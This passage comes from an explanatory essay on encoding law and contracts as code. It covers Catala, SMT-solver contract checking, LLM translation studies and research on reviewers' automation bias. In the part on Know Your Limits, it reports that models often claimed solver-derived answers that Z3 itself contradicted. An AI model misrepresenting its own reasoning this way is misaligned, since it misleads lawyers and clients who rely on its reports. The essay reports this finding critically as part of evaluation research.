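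They also formalised, in about 1,500 lines, the rules for French family benefits set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program's results matched those of the government's online simulator. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They noticed that it lacked the rule in article L755-12 that the income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code.

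The missing rule was an error in the software, not in the law. The researchers found it by reading, without help from the conflict check. Formalising the law still helped, because they had just worked through every article and knew what the code should contain.

The housing benefits program exposed a small gap in the law. Several articles depend on a person's age, but it isn't always clear when someone reaches a given age. For example, a person born on 29 February 2008 turns 18 in 2026, which has no 29 February, so the birthday could count as 28 February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala now stops when it would have to round a date, unless the coder has chosen a rounding rule. The coder should justify the choice, for instance with a legal reference.

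A small test suggests that lawyers can follow Catala code but may miss errors in it. Merigoux and colleagues changed one "at most" comparison to "at least" in part of the Section 121 program, then showed it to 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging for such a short introduction, and the students did not know American tax law. Still, five students were willing to sign off on incorrect code. Running the program on one case with a known answer might well have exposed the error.

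Official use of Catala is still limited. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has used it to code parts of the country's tax law, which is far short of using it to calculate everyone's tax bill. The administration was separately moving its income tax system to Mlang, a different tool described in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. In 2020 New South Wales used another language to translate its community gaming regulation into code, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool on the result. Sites that use Publicodes, another French language for rules, run several million simulations a month, and they include a public service for businesses.

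### Language models that write Catala

Each section of a tax law takes hours to code by hand, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. Autoformalisation, in which a model translates the law into code, would make the work much faster. *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024) reported that better prompts helped models write Catala code that compiled, but that the models did poorly on tax rules whose meaning depends on context.

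*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested models on 89 provisions that people had already translated into Catala. GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2.2% of them with no examples and for 88.8% with 16. The best two of the smaller models trained on Catala code for the study reached 93.3%. Newer models would probably do better.

The percentages measure whether the code is grammatical, and the study's other scores measure its similarity to the human translation, so neither shows whether the program pays people the right amount. In one example, a model invented an end date of 31 December 2023 for a provision that the human coders had ended on 1 October. Catala's conflict check might catch this if the program also contained the provision that applied from October, because two amounts would then apply at once. In another example, the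 model left out an exception introduced by "except in the case of". That code was also ungrammatical, so it would not have run, but a valid program with a missing exception would run normally and give some people the wrong result. Lorenzo and colleagues think the models can help lawyers and programmers who work in pairs, but do not claim that the code is usable as it stands.

A better test runs the generated code on cases with known answers. *Law to Code* does this for the first part of Germany's corporate income tax statute, using 86 invented scenarios and an evaluation by a legal expert. But an incorrect program can still pass every case if the person who wrote the expected answers made the same error about the statute as the model.

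*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) avoided this by using outside records. The question was whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date, and the records were 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies about their own status. Bae first wrote a program by hand, though not in Catala. It agreed with the companies 83% to 86% of the time, and 89% to 90% once it included a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. A coder who worked only from the main text of the law would have missed that provision.

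Bae then had four language models write the rules. Giving a model the right provisions raised its program's score less when Bae graded the program against the companies' records than against Bae's own reading of the law. Part of this difference comes from how Bae set up the comparison, but the difference still supports the warning that a program can score well because it encodes the same interpretation its grader uses. The records can also be wrong, since a company can misjudge its own status.

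### Choices that the coder makes

Bae also had to choose between two readings of the transitional provision, which differed on whether companies above the size limits received a three-year grace period after March 2018. The readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the companies' statements agreed with Bae's choice in 130 of them. A program has to apply one reading to every company, including those that had good reasons to prefer the other.

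Such choices are common. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act and produced different programs unless they had first agreed on key terms. Bae also cites a study in which a researcher applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the 2022 votes and got different sets of elected deputies.

Open-textured words such as "reasonable" are harder to encode because someone has to judge how they apply to each new set of facts. Catala can treat "the tenant made reasonable efforts" as a yes-or-no question for an official to answer, then apply the rest of the rule. Tax law suits Catala partly because it has fewer such words. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) extends the approach to a Dutch insolvency rule under which transactions that harm creditors can be undone. People wrote the Catala program by hand, and a language model answers the questions that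 require judgment. The program applies the rule consistently, but a wrong answer from the model still produces a wrong result, even if the compiler has been proved correct.

A German rule on the minimum number of procedures hospitals must perform shows how much can depend on one phrase. Health insurers may refuse a hospital if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of sites below the minimum that were still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%. A program that checked only the minimum would have got many of those decisions wrong.

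### If the text and the code differ

As long as only the statute's text is law, an error in the code is an official's mistake, and a person can challenge it by citing the statute. If the code were binding, the error itself would be law, and the overseas families whom OpenFisca's code did not account for would have had no rule to cite against it.

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by law and computing researchers, objects that coders usually have no legal authority to settle what a statute means, although people may treat their programs as authoritative. Courts also keep reinterpreting statutes, so someone must update the code even when the legislature has changed nothing. Because a provision's meaning may depend on court decisions and fundamental rights, code written beside a single text can leave out part of the law.

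Supporters reply that people already interpret the law in code, mostly out of sight. SPRIND's *Law as Code*, a proposal from Germany's federal innovation agency, points out that thousands of public bodies and businesses each translate the same statutes into their own software. It calls for the state to publish every law as text and as official code that all of them could use. Lawyers could then find each choice of interpretation in one public place and dispute it. An error in the official code would affect everyone using it, as the copied paragraph in the Scion agreements affected three ventures, but one correction would fix it everywhere.

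Their answer on open-textured words is to code only the parts of the law that are calculations and leave judgement to people. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the division of labour as "LLMs translate, formal systems verify, humans adjudicate". Verification can show that the code has no conflicts or gaps, but not that a $150 allowance should have been $250. Catching that error requires a specification, a precise statement of what the text is supposed to achieve, such as a table of what ten sample families should receive. The people who settled the policy would have to write it separately from the draft, because a table calculated from the draft would contain the same mistake.

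SPRIND does not settle which version would prevail if the official text and code differed. The safer rule is that the text prevails and anyone can report a difference as a bug. Supporters would still get most of what they want, including shared software and conflict checks before a vote, and legislators would not have to enact code that few of them can read.

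## Checking a contract with a logic solver

Catala suits tax and benefit law because those statutes are mostly rules for calculating amounts. A contract mostly sets out what each party must do, by when, and what happens if they don't. A logic solver can test whether such terms are consistent by checking all possible dates and amounts at once, instead of running the contract on one case at a time.

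### What a solver does

A solver receives a list of constraints on unknown quantities and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Given x > 0 and x + y < 0, it might return x = 0.9 and y = −2. Contract checkers use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. Satisfiability means that a solution exists, and the theories are built-in rules for things like whole numbers and equality.

Constraints often contain alternatives, such as "the seller repairs the defect or pays compensation". The solver picks one alternative from each constraint and checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all hold. If they can't, it records which of them clashed, so it doesn't repeat that combination, and tries another. It stops when it finds a solution or has ruled out every combination. Contract checkers normally use only kinds of formula for which this search always ends with an answer.

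If there is no solution, the solver has proved that no combination of values can satisfy all the constraints, which test cases alone could not establish. It can also list a small group of constraints that conflict, so the drafter knows which clauses to reread.

The same search can prove that a statement follows from a contract. The checker searches for a situation in which the contract's terms hold but the statement is false. If none exists, the statement follows.

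### A right to sue that no buyer can use

Suppose an agreement to sell a company gives the buyer 14 days from closing, the day the sale completes, to notify the seller of a defect. The seller then has 28 days to fix it, and the buyer can sue only after that. Let n be the day of the notice and s the day of the lawsuit, both counted from closing.

| Clause | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The buyer must give notice within 14 days of closing | 0 ≤ n ≤ 14 |
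| The buyer must wait 28 days for a cure before suing | s > n + 28 |
| The buyer must sue no later than day 28 | s ≤ 28 |

These constraints have no solution. Since n is at least 0, s must be more than 28, which the last clause forbids. The 14-day deadline does not contribute to the conflict, so a longer notice period would not help. Each clause looks ordinary on its own, and in a long agreement they could be many pages apart.

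If the drafter changes the last day to sue from day 28 to day 30, the solver finds a solution in which the buyer gives notice on the day of closing and sues on day 29. But a buyer who gives notice on day 10 still cannot sue. The checker therefore also needs to test whether any permitted notice date leaves no day on which to sue.

| Last day to sue | Can any buyer sue? | Can every buyer who gave notice in time sue? |
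|---|---|---|
| Day 28 | No | No |
| Day 30 | Yes | No, only after notice on day 0 or 1 |
| Day 42 | Yes | No, notice on day 14 comes too late |
| Day 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Day 90 | Yes | Yes |

A buyer who gives notice on day 14 has to wait until day 43. Day 42 is an easy mistake, because 14 and 28 add up to 42.

A limit of 60 days passes both tests. If the parties agreed on 90, the buyer has lost 30 days and the solver finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, the solver needs a specification of what the parties agreed, which has to come from the term sheet or the emails, not the draft. For a single number, a person could compare the two documents. The solver is more useful when a requirement depends on several clauses, because no single clause states the result. Suppose the parties agreed that the buyer would always have at least 30 days to sue after the cure period ended. With a limit of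 60 days, a buyer who gives notice on day 14 has only 18 days to sue, from day 43 to day 60.

### ContractCheck

*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool that searches for such conflicts in share purchase agreements, which are often used to sell companies. The team of computer scientists and lawyers worked with agreements under German law. These agreements are meant to settle everything in their own text, so a checker needs relatively little information about the surrounding statutes.

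A person first matches each clause to a "block", a piece of standard wording with blanks for names, dates and amounts. Behind each block is a formula that the user never has to read. For a duty that someone performs on day d, it is roughly:

d = −1, or (due date ≤ d ≤ expiry date, and the party is able to perform)

The value −1 means that nobody performed the duty. ContractCheck sends the formulas to Z3, a solver developed at Microsoft Research, to check whether the parties can perform each duty on its own and whether they can carry out the contract as a whole.

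In the main example, Eva sells Chris a pretzel bakery for €40,000. Closing is 28 days after signing, and she guarantees that the bakery can bake 10,000 pretzels a day. Another clause transfers the shares in the bakery to a bank as security, so Eva no longer owns what she has promised to sell. ContractCheck displays the two conflicting clauses side by side. The warning is a reason to look at them again, but the contract may not be defective, because lawyers can resolve the conflict, for instance by having the bank release the shares at closing.

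The contract as a whole still passes, because Chris can pay on day 28 and withdraw on day 29. A contract can therefore pass a check for overall consistency even if the buyer never gets what he is paying for under it. The tool also finds that the deadlines conflict. Chris has 14 days after closing to complain about the pretzels, and Eva then has 28 days to fix the problem and another 14 to pay compensation. These periods add up to 56 days, but Chris's claims expire after 42.

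The published example also contains an error that the solver could not find. The contract's text sets compensation at €100 for every 100 pretzels that the bakery cannot bake, but the formula in the matching block uses €1,000. If the bakery could bake only 5,000 pretzels a day, Eva would owe €5,000 under the text and €50,000 under the formula, which is more than the price of the bakery. Khoja and colleagues consider such mismatches rather unlikely, because the lawyers on the team reviewed the formalisation of each type of claim. This error got past that review, though it does no harm because the contract is made up.

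A more realistic test used a 21-page template in German and English, taken from a German book of standard forms, adapted and given five deliberate errors.

| Planted error | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|
| The seller owns 100% of the shares but guarantees owning 90% | Both cannot be true |
| Compensation starts at €20,000, but the total cannot exceed 1% of the €1.8 million price | The cap is €18,000, so the seller never pays anything |
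| The seller guarantees that nobody else has rights over the company's land | The company has no land |
| An extra payment no longer depends on the seller having received the annual accounts | The payment can fall due before the accounts arrive |
| Interest on the price starts after the latest possible closing date | The buyer has already paid by then |

ContractCheck found all five planted errors. It ran the solver 109 times, and no run took more than 0.03 seconds. The planted errors caused all eight of its warnings. There were more warnings than errors because the compensation cap alone blocked four claims. The check of the contract as a whole again found no problem.

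The researchers both chose the errors and designed the checks, so finding all five does not establish a catch rate for real drafts. The errors are at least realistic. The last resembles the interest date that Spellbook flagged in a technology company's bonds. The running times do not include translating 21 pages into blocks by hand. It is also unknown how much of a typical agreement the existing blocks cover.

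A firm could avoid that translation by assembling the contract from blocks that supply both the wording and the formulas. This might work well for standard clauses. Khoja and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text in international company acquisitions changes little or not at all from deal to deal. Custom clauses would still need new formulas, and a drafter has the fewest tested phrasings to rely on when writing them.

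### Models that translate contracts into logic

A language model could do the translation in minutes. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models did this with extracts from real nondisclosure agreements. Each example paired an extract with a statement, and the task was to decide whether the statement followed from the extract, contradicted it, or did neither.

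The researchers first had to relabel the examples, because the original labels reflected how people would normally read the text. One extract allowed the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. The statement was that the recipient could not use it for any purpose other than those "stated in the Agreement". This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which many readers would assume but the extract does not establish. The relabelling changed 109 labels, most often from "follows" to "neither". Even under strict rules, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples.

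The final set had 610 examples, including altered versions of some. The researchers compared a model's direct answers with two methods that began with a translation into logic. In one, they asked the model to run the solver and report the answer. In the other, they ran Z3 on the translation themselves. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Translation, then the answer the model reported | Translation, then Z3's actual answer |
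|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models' reported answers scored higher than the answers Z3 gave from their translations. This doesn't show that the models reason better than the solver, because Z3 has to follow the formulas even when the translation is bad, while a model can ignore them and judge from the wording. The models often presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning when Z3, run on the same formulas, gave a different one. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the code that never worked, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. A lawyer who relies on a solver's result should therefore get it from the solver's own output, not from a model's report.

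The models also added their own assumptions. For example, one extract required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and a duty that survived the end of the agreement. Less often, the models overlooked a constraint in their own formulas.

Using the real solver still reduced one important kind of error. When Claude answered directly, it wrongly found that a statement followed from the extract, when the right answer was "neither", in 20.3% of all examples. With Z3 the figure was 3.9%. Such errors could make a client believe in a protection that the contract does not give.

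Newer models have replaced the five in the study, and some of these problems are probably already smaller. After up to three repair attempts, all of Claude's code ran, but 28.7% of Llama's output was unusable. Disagreement over which assumptions a contract permits will probably last longer, because trained people also disagree about this.

Translation errors have more direct consequences in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 turn five ordinary contracts into smart contracts. They worked with two lawyers to map every sequence of events that each original contract allowed, then checked which of those sequences the 20 resulting programs reproduced.

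All the models wrote grammatically valid code. The four programs for a simple shipping contract all reproduced every sequence, but six of the 20 programs reproduced none. Three of those six were for a digital currency's terms of service, which let the company suspend the service, and they had no function for pausing it. The fourth program for those terms, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reproduced half the sequences.

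Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one of the three programs that had no pause function. The program did nothing that the terms prohibited. Its error was an omission, like the one in the Zwolle wedding speech, so a reviewer could find it only by checking the code for each term.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A solver can also prove a statement that is true only because the specification is faulty. Under the contract with the 28-day limit, no buyer can sue in time, so the solver would find no exception to the claim that every buyer who sues in time recovers the full price. It would also confirm that every such buyer recovers nothing. A checker should therefore test whether the constraints have a solution before asking what follows from them.

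A specification that is merely too weak is harder to notice. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in software, using Verus, a tool that proves that a program meets its specification. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection, so [9] would have met the specification for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. Verus accepted the proof because the program met the specification.

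Four systems, running models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek, produced 13,716 programs with specifications and proofs for 762 tasks, and Verus accepted about half. The researchers then checked the accepted specifications for empty requirements, tried them on sample cases and compared them with trusted specifications. Only 42.3% of those they could assess passed all three checks. Some of the other 57.7% were correct, because Verus sometimes fails to prove that two equivalent specifications match. The sample cases give firmer evidence of errors, and 23.6% of the accepted specifications failed at least one sample case.

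Specifications matter more now that proofs take less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in work with Anthropic's partner Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that errors in the model's reasoning do little harm in this work because a small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the VerusEval results support their conclusion.

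Translating a contract's text and finding out what the parties want take longer than the proof itself, which took ContractCheck's solver a fraction of a second. Making proofs easier therefore helps less with contracts than with software. Many of the properties that programmers prove, such as that a program never crashes with a memory error, are also the same for every program. Contracts have a few such general properties, for instance that no two clauses contradict each other and that a party can use every right it has. ContractCheck tests these without a description of the deal. But no general rule can determine whether the buyer should have 60 days or 90, because that depends on the deal.

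Models can also help write specifications. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had models infer them from programmers' comments and function names, and found that the resulting specifications were generally sound and caught real bugs. For a contract, a model could work from the term sheet, which is short and already approved by the parties, at least for the points it covers.

### Checking the translation and the specification

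One remedy is to have a model translate the formulas back into English, so that a lawyer who cannot read logic can compare the result with the clause. In the pretzel contract, the lawyer would have seen "€1,000 for every 100 pretzels" next to "€100 for every 100 pretzels". The model should not see the original clause, because it may repeat the clause instead of translating the formula. Labels can also mislead the lawyer. A formula that contains the label "reasonable_notice" will be translated as "reasonable notice", though the solver treats the label only as true or false and has no rule for deciding which.

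Software can automate much of the comparison by formalising the English again and checking whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses this kind of round trip and, when it fails, identifies the translation step that went wrong and repairs only that step. But a round trip starts from the draft, so if the draft has 60 days where the parties agreed on 90, the comparison still succeeds.

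Another remedy is to have two models translate the contract separately, then use the solver to find a case where the translations disagree. Suppose notice is due within 14 days of closing, and one translation counts the day of closing as day 0 while the other counts it as day 1. The solver would return a notice given 14 days after closing, which is in time under the first reading and late under the second. The drafter then knows that the clause is ambiguous and can fix it before the parties sign.

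Agreement between models can even expose an error in a trusted specification. In *VerusEval*, a reference specification for a program that finds the smallest number in a list did not require the answer to be in the list, but all 11 accepted specifications, from five models, did. Once the researchers added the requirement to the reference, 10 of the 11 matched it. They chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often the method works. Models can also miss the same errors, and translations of the same draft all repeat its mistakes.

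*Know Your Limits* proposes a way to handle unstated assumptions. When the solver cannot confirm a conclusion, it could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept those assumptions, for example that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. This would limit the lawyer's work to a few specific questions, but nobody has yet tested the method on these contracts.

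Sample scenarios are the best of these remedies for finding a mismatch between the draft and the deal, provided that someone who knows the deal writes down the expected answers before reading the draft. For the notice clause, two useful scenarios would be a lawsuit on day 90, which the parties agreed to allow, and one on day 91, which they did not. The 60-day draft would wrongly bar the lawsuit on day 90. A lawsuit on day 50 would not reveal the error, because both the 60-day and 90-day limits allow it.

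VerusEval's sample cases caught 81.8% of 943 deliberate changes to correct specifications. Some changes went undetected because each invalid case broke two rules, so it still failed after the researchers removed one. The same can happen with a contract if, for example, the draft omits the 14-day notice deadline. A scenario with notice on day 20 and a lawsuit on day 95 would not expose the omission, because the lawsuit is too late anyway. A scenario with notice on day 20 and a lawsuit on day 60 would expose it, because only the notice is late and the draft would wrongly allow the lawsuit.

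## What experiments show about human review

Solvers, citation checkers and sample scenarios can flag problems, but a person still reads the text and approves it. Researchers can measure how well that works by giving reviewers a text with known errors and counting how many they find. Nobody appears to have published such a test with practising lawyers and AI-drafted contracts, statutes or deeds. In the nearest legal experiment, from July 2026, law students checked creditors' court files. Much of the other evidence on reviewers comes from medicine.

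### Law students checking debt claims

In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a consumer debt respond. The creditor can then ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant without hearing the other side. Court staff are often the only people who could notice a defective claim, and they spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue on. In 10% the amounts did not match and the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Of the 188 cases, 92 came from the court's incoming requests. The court rejected none of these,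 although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A typical case file was about 55 pages long. One group worked unaided, while the other also saw recommendations from an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1, which quoted the passages in the file that it relied on. The researchers based the right answers on the majority view of three trained assistants who had checked each file separately.

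| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last payment date is proved and recent enough | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| The debtor's last known address is stated and proved | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| The creditor asks for no more than the complaint claimed | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| The balance owed is stated and proved | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Every later owner of the debt is named and proved | 6 | 50% | 50% |
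| All five together | 89 | 75% | 84% |

The last row is calculated from the other five and counts each defect once for every student who reviewed the case. Unaided students missed about a quarter of the defects. With the assistant they caught eight more, but six of those came from one requirement, which involves comparing the amounts in two documents. The other changes were one or two defects each and could easily be chance.

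Students also objected to many claims that were fine. On these five requirements, only about a third of unaided students' objections were right, compared with about half for students who had the assistant. Most of the assistant's benefit came from preventing false objections, which matter because a court can also err by rejecting a good claim. Overall, the assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by a quarter.

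Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they sometimes followed one on a case that unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements in the study. Students who used it were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from having students review the assistant's recommendations, compared with the assistant alone.

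These figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating a lawyer's catch rate, but they may be too high for AI-drafted contracts. The files contained the information needed to expose each defect, and the students had a list of what to look for. A lawyer reviewing a long agreement usually has no such list and may not have the emails in which the parties settled the price. But the students were new to debt cases, and experienced staff with ten minutes per file might catch more.

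### Faster and better work, with few figures on errors

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

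The next trial tested newer tools on 127 students. Each student completed two assignments unaided, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and writes from them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments and quality improved in four. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, the only assignment that involved drafting operative text.

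The researchers also counted hallucinations in the finished work and found 4 in the assignments completed without AI, 3 in those completed with Vincent and 11 in those completed with o1-preview. vLex, the company that makes Vincent, announced in a press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), that its tool produced "even fewer than humans", but the difference was a single hallucination. The gap between 4 and 11 is more suggestive, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight if the true rates were equal.

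These counts don't show what share of the hallucinations the students caught, because nobody recorded how many the tools produced before the students edited the text. The 11 left in the finished o1-preview work could remain from 12, of which the students caught one (8%), or from 110, of which they caught 99 (90%).

Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota have since tested using AI only for the final revision. About 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A final revision with AI may therefore damage a text that was already right, so whoever signs it needs to check the changes. Schwarcz told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that fatigue and time pressure may also have affected this stage.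 Both are common when a deal is about to close, so the result may apply better to practice than one from rested students would.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), published by a Harvard law and economics centre, reports an experiment on how software should present its help. In it, 206 law students were asked to find passages in a legal complaint and judge its quality. When AI highlighted parts of the complaint, students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss in the quality of their work. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and the summary and highlighting together saved less time than highlighting alone. A summary may help less because it is another text to read, whereas a highlight leads the reader to the original words.

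The experiment shows that highlighting saves time, but not that it helps reviewers catch errors, because the students were not looking for planted mistakes. An earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe came closer to testing this, since it had two legally trained employees review AI summaries of complaints for correctness. One kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, and in interviews they said they trusted the summaries more. They may have been faster because they found the evidence sooner or because they checked less of it, and only a count of the errors they missed could show which.

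### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements now come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

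| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but still made errors on more than half of them. This is a concern for a firm that relies on a senior partner's sign-off. However, a lawyer checking a contract can often open a document that settles the question, while the radiologists had only the mammogram and their own judgement.

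Whether a lawyer checks an AI draft probably depends on how much work checking takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. It also reports that explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. If the same holds in law, citations to real sources that don't support the claim would be more likely to get through than invented citations, because they are harder to check. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than plain citation errors.

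Reviewers do much better when they already know the facts. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into notes, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check the note against memory. A lawyer who negotiated a deal can do the same with a draft, but the lawyer who reviewed General Motors' termination statements had never worked on the loan that one of them released.

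Omissions, like the one in the Zwolle wedding speech, are harder to spot even then. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention and six omissions. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The omissions may not have mattered much, since doctors writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes.

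It is also hard for outsiders to tell how carefully someone reviewed a text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 143 of 960 AI-drafted clinic notes had no edits. Some doctors changed about 2% of the words on average and others as much as 69%. Specialty and personal style explain part of that range, and an unedited note may have been correct. But all these notes would count as "reviewed by a doctor", whether or not the doctor read them closely.

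People can also give AI too little credit. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments in which evaluators rated identical texts lower when a label attributed them to AI. A lawyer who is told that a chatbot wrote a clause might therefore judge it more strictly, but could dislike its style and still miss a wrong number in it.

### Rare errors

A reviewer who has read a thousand correct clauses will probably read the next one less carefully, because careful reading has turned up no errors. In laboratory versions of airport luggage screening, people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rarer. Searching an image differs from reading a contract, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on lawyers. The Los Angeles court might be an example, but its staff had so little time per case that they might have missed serious defects even if defects had been common.

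Better models make this problem more likely. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 US federal judges had taken earlier, a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. The judges sometimes departed from the legally correct answer, but GPT-5 made no errors. Someone reviewing such a model's work on similar problems could go months without finding anything to correct.

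Suppose an old drafting tool makes an average of two errors per agreement and a lawyer catches 70% of them, so 0.6 remain. A better tool makes only 0.5 errors per agreement, and the lawyer, who now seldom finds any, catches 40% of them, so 0.3 remain. The client is better off, even though the lawyer now removes 0.2 errors per agreement instead of 1.4. Even without review, the new tool's drafts would have fewer errors than the old tool's reviewed drafts.

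A better model can therefore still be a good choice even if reviewers become less vigilant. The drop in vigilance becomes dangerous if people assume that review works as well as it used to. A firm might use the new tool for much larger deals, or stop checking drafts against the term sheet because a partner reads everything anyway. The lawyer's old record of catching errors would not be evidence that either decision was safe.

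Experiencing a failure may restore reviewers' attention. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across a fabricated citation said they checked more often. This is weak evidence because the students reported their own habits, and those who check more are also more likely to find a fabricated citation. But it fits the mammogram experiment, where the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

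### What a second reviewer adds

Many organisations respond to the risk of a missed error by requiring a second person to sign off, but how much that helps depends on what that person does. The hypothetical agreement with 400 items and two expected errors can illustrate this, assuming that reviewers introduce no errors of their own.

| Review | Errors expected to remain | Drafts with no errors |
|---|---|---|
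| No review | 2 | 13% |
| One reviewer, who catches 70% | 0.6 | 55% |
| A second, independent reviewer, who also catches 70% | 0.18 | 84% |
| A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches 20% of what is left | 0.48 | 62% |

The general formula is

remaining errors = E × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where E is the number of errors in the draft, c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and c₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the errors that the first missed. In practice c₂ is often low. A reviewer who sees a colleague's initials on every page has some reason to skim, and the first reviewer may also relax because someone else will look later. The judges who signed orders citing invented cases had relied in the same way on the lawyers or staff who wrote them.

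The errors that survive a first review are also likely to be the ones that are hard to catch. Suppose that of the two expected errors, 0.5 are mismatches with the deal that only the term sheet would reveal. The first reviewer, who reads the draft alone, catches 1.4 of the other 1.5. A second person who also reads only the draft can remove at most the last 0.1, however careful and independent they are, so at least 0.5 errors remain. If the second person instead compares the draft with the term sheet and catches 80% of the mismatches, 0.2 errors remain, so giving them the term sheet helps more here than giving them more time.

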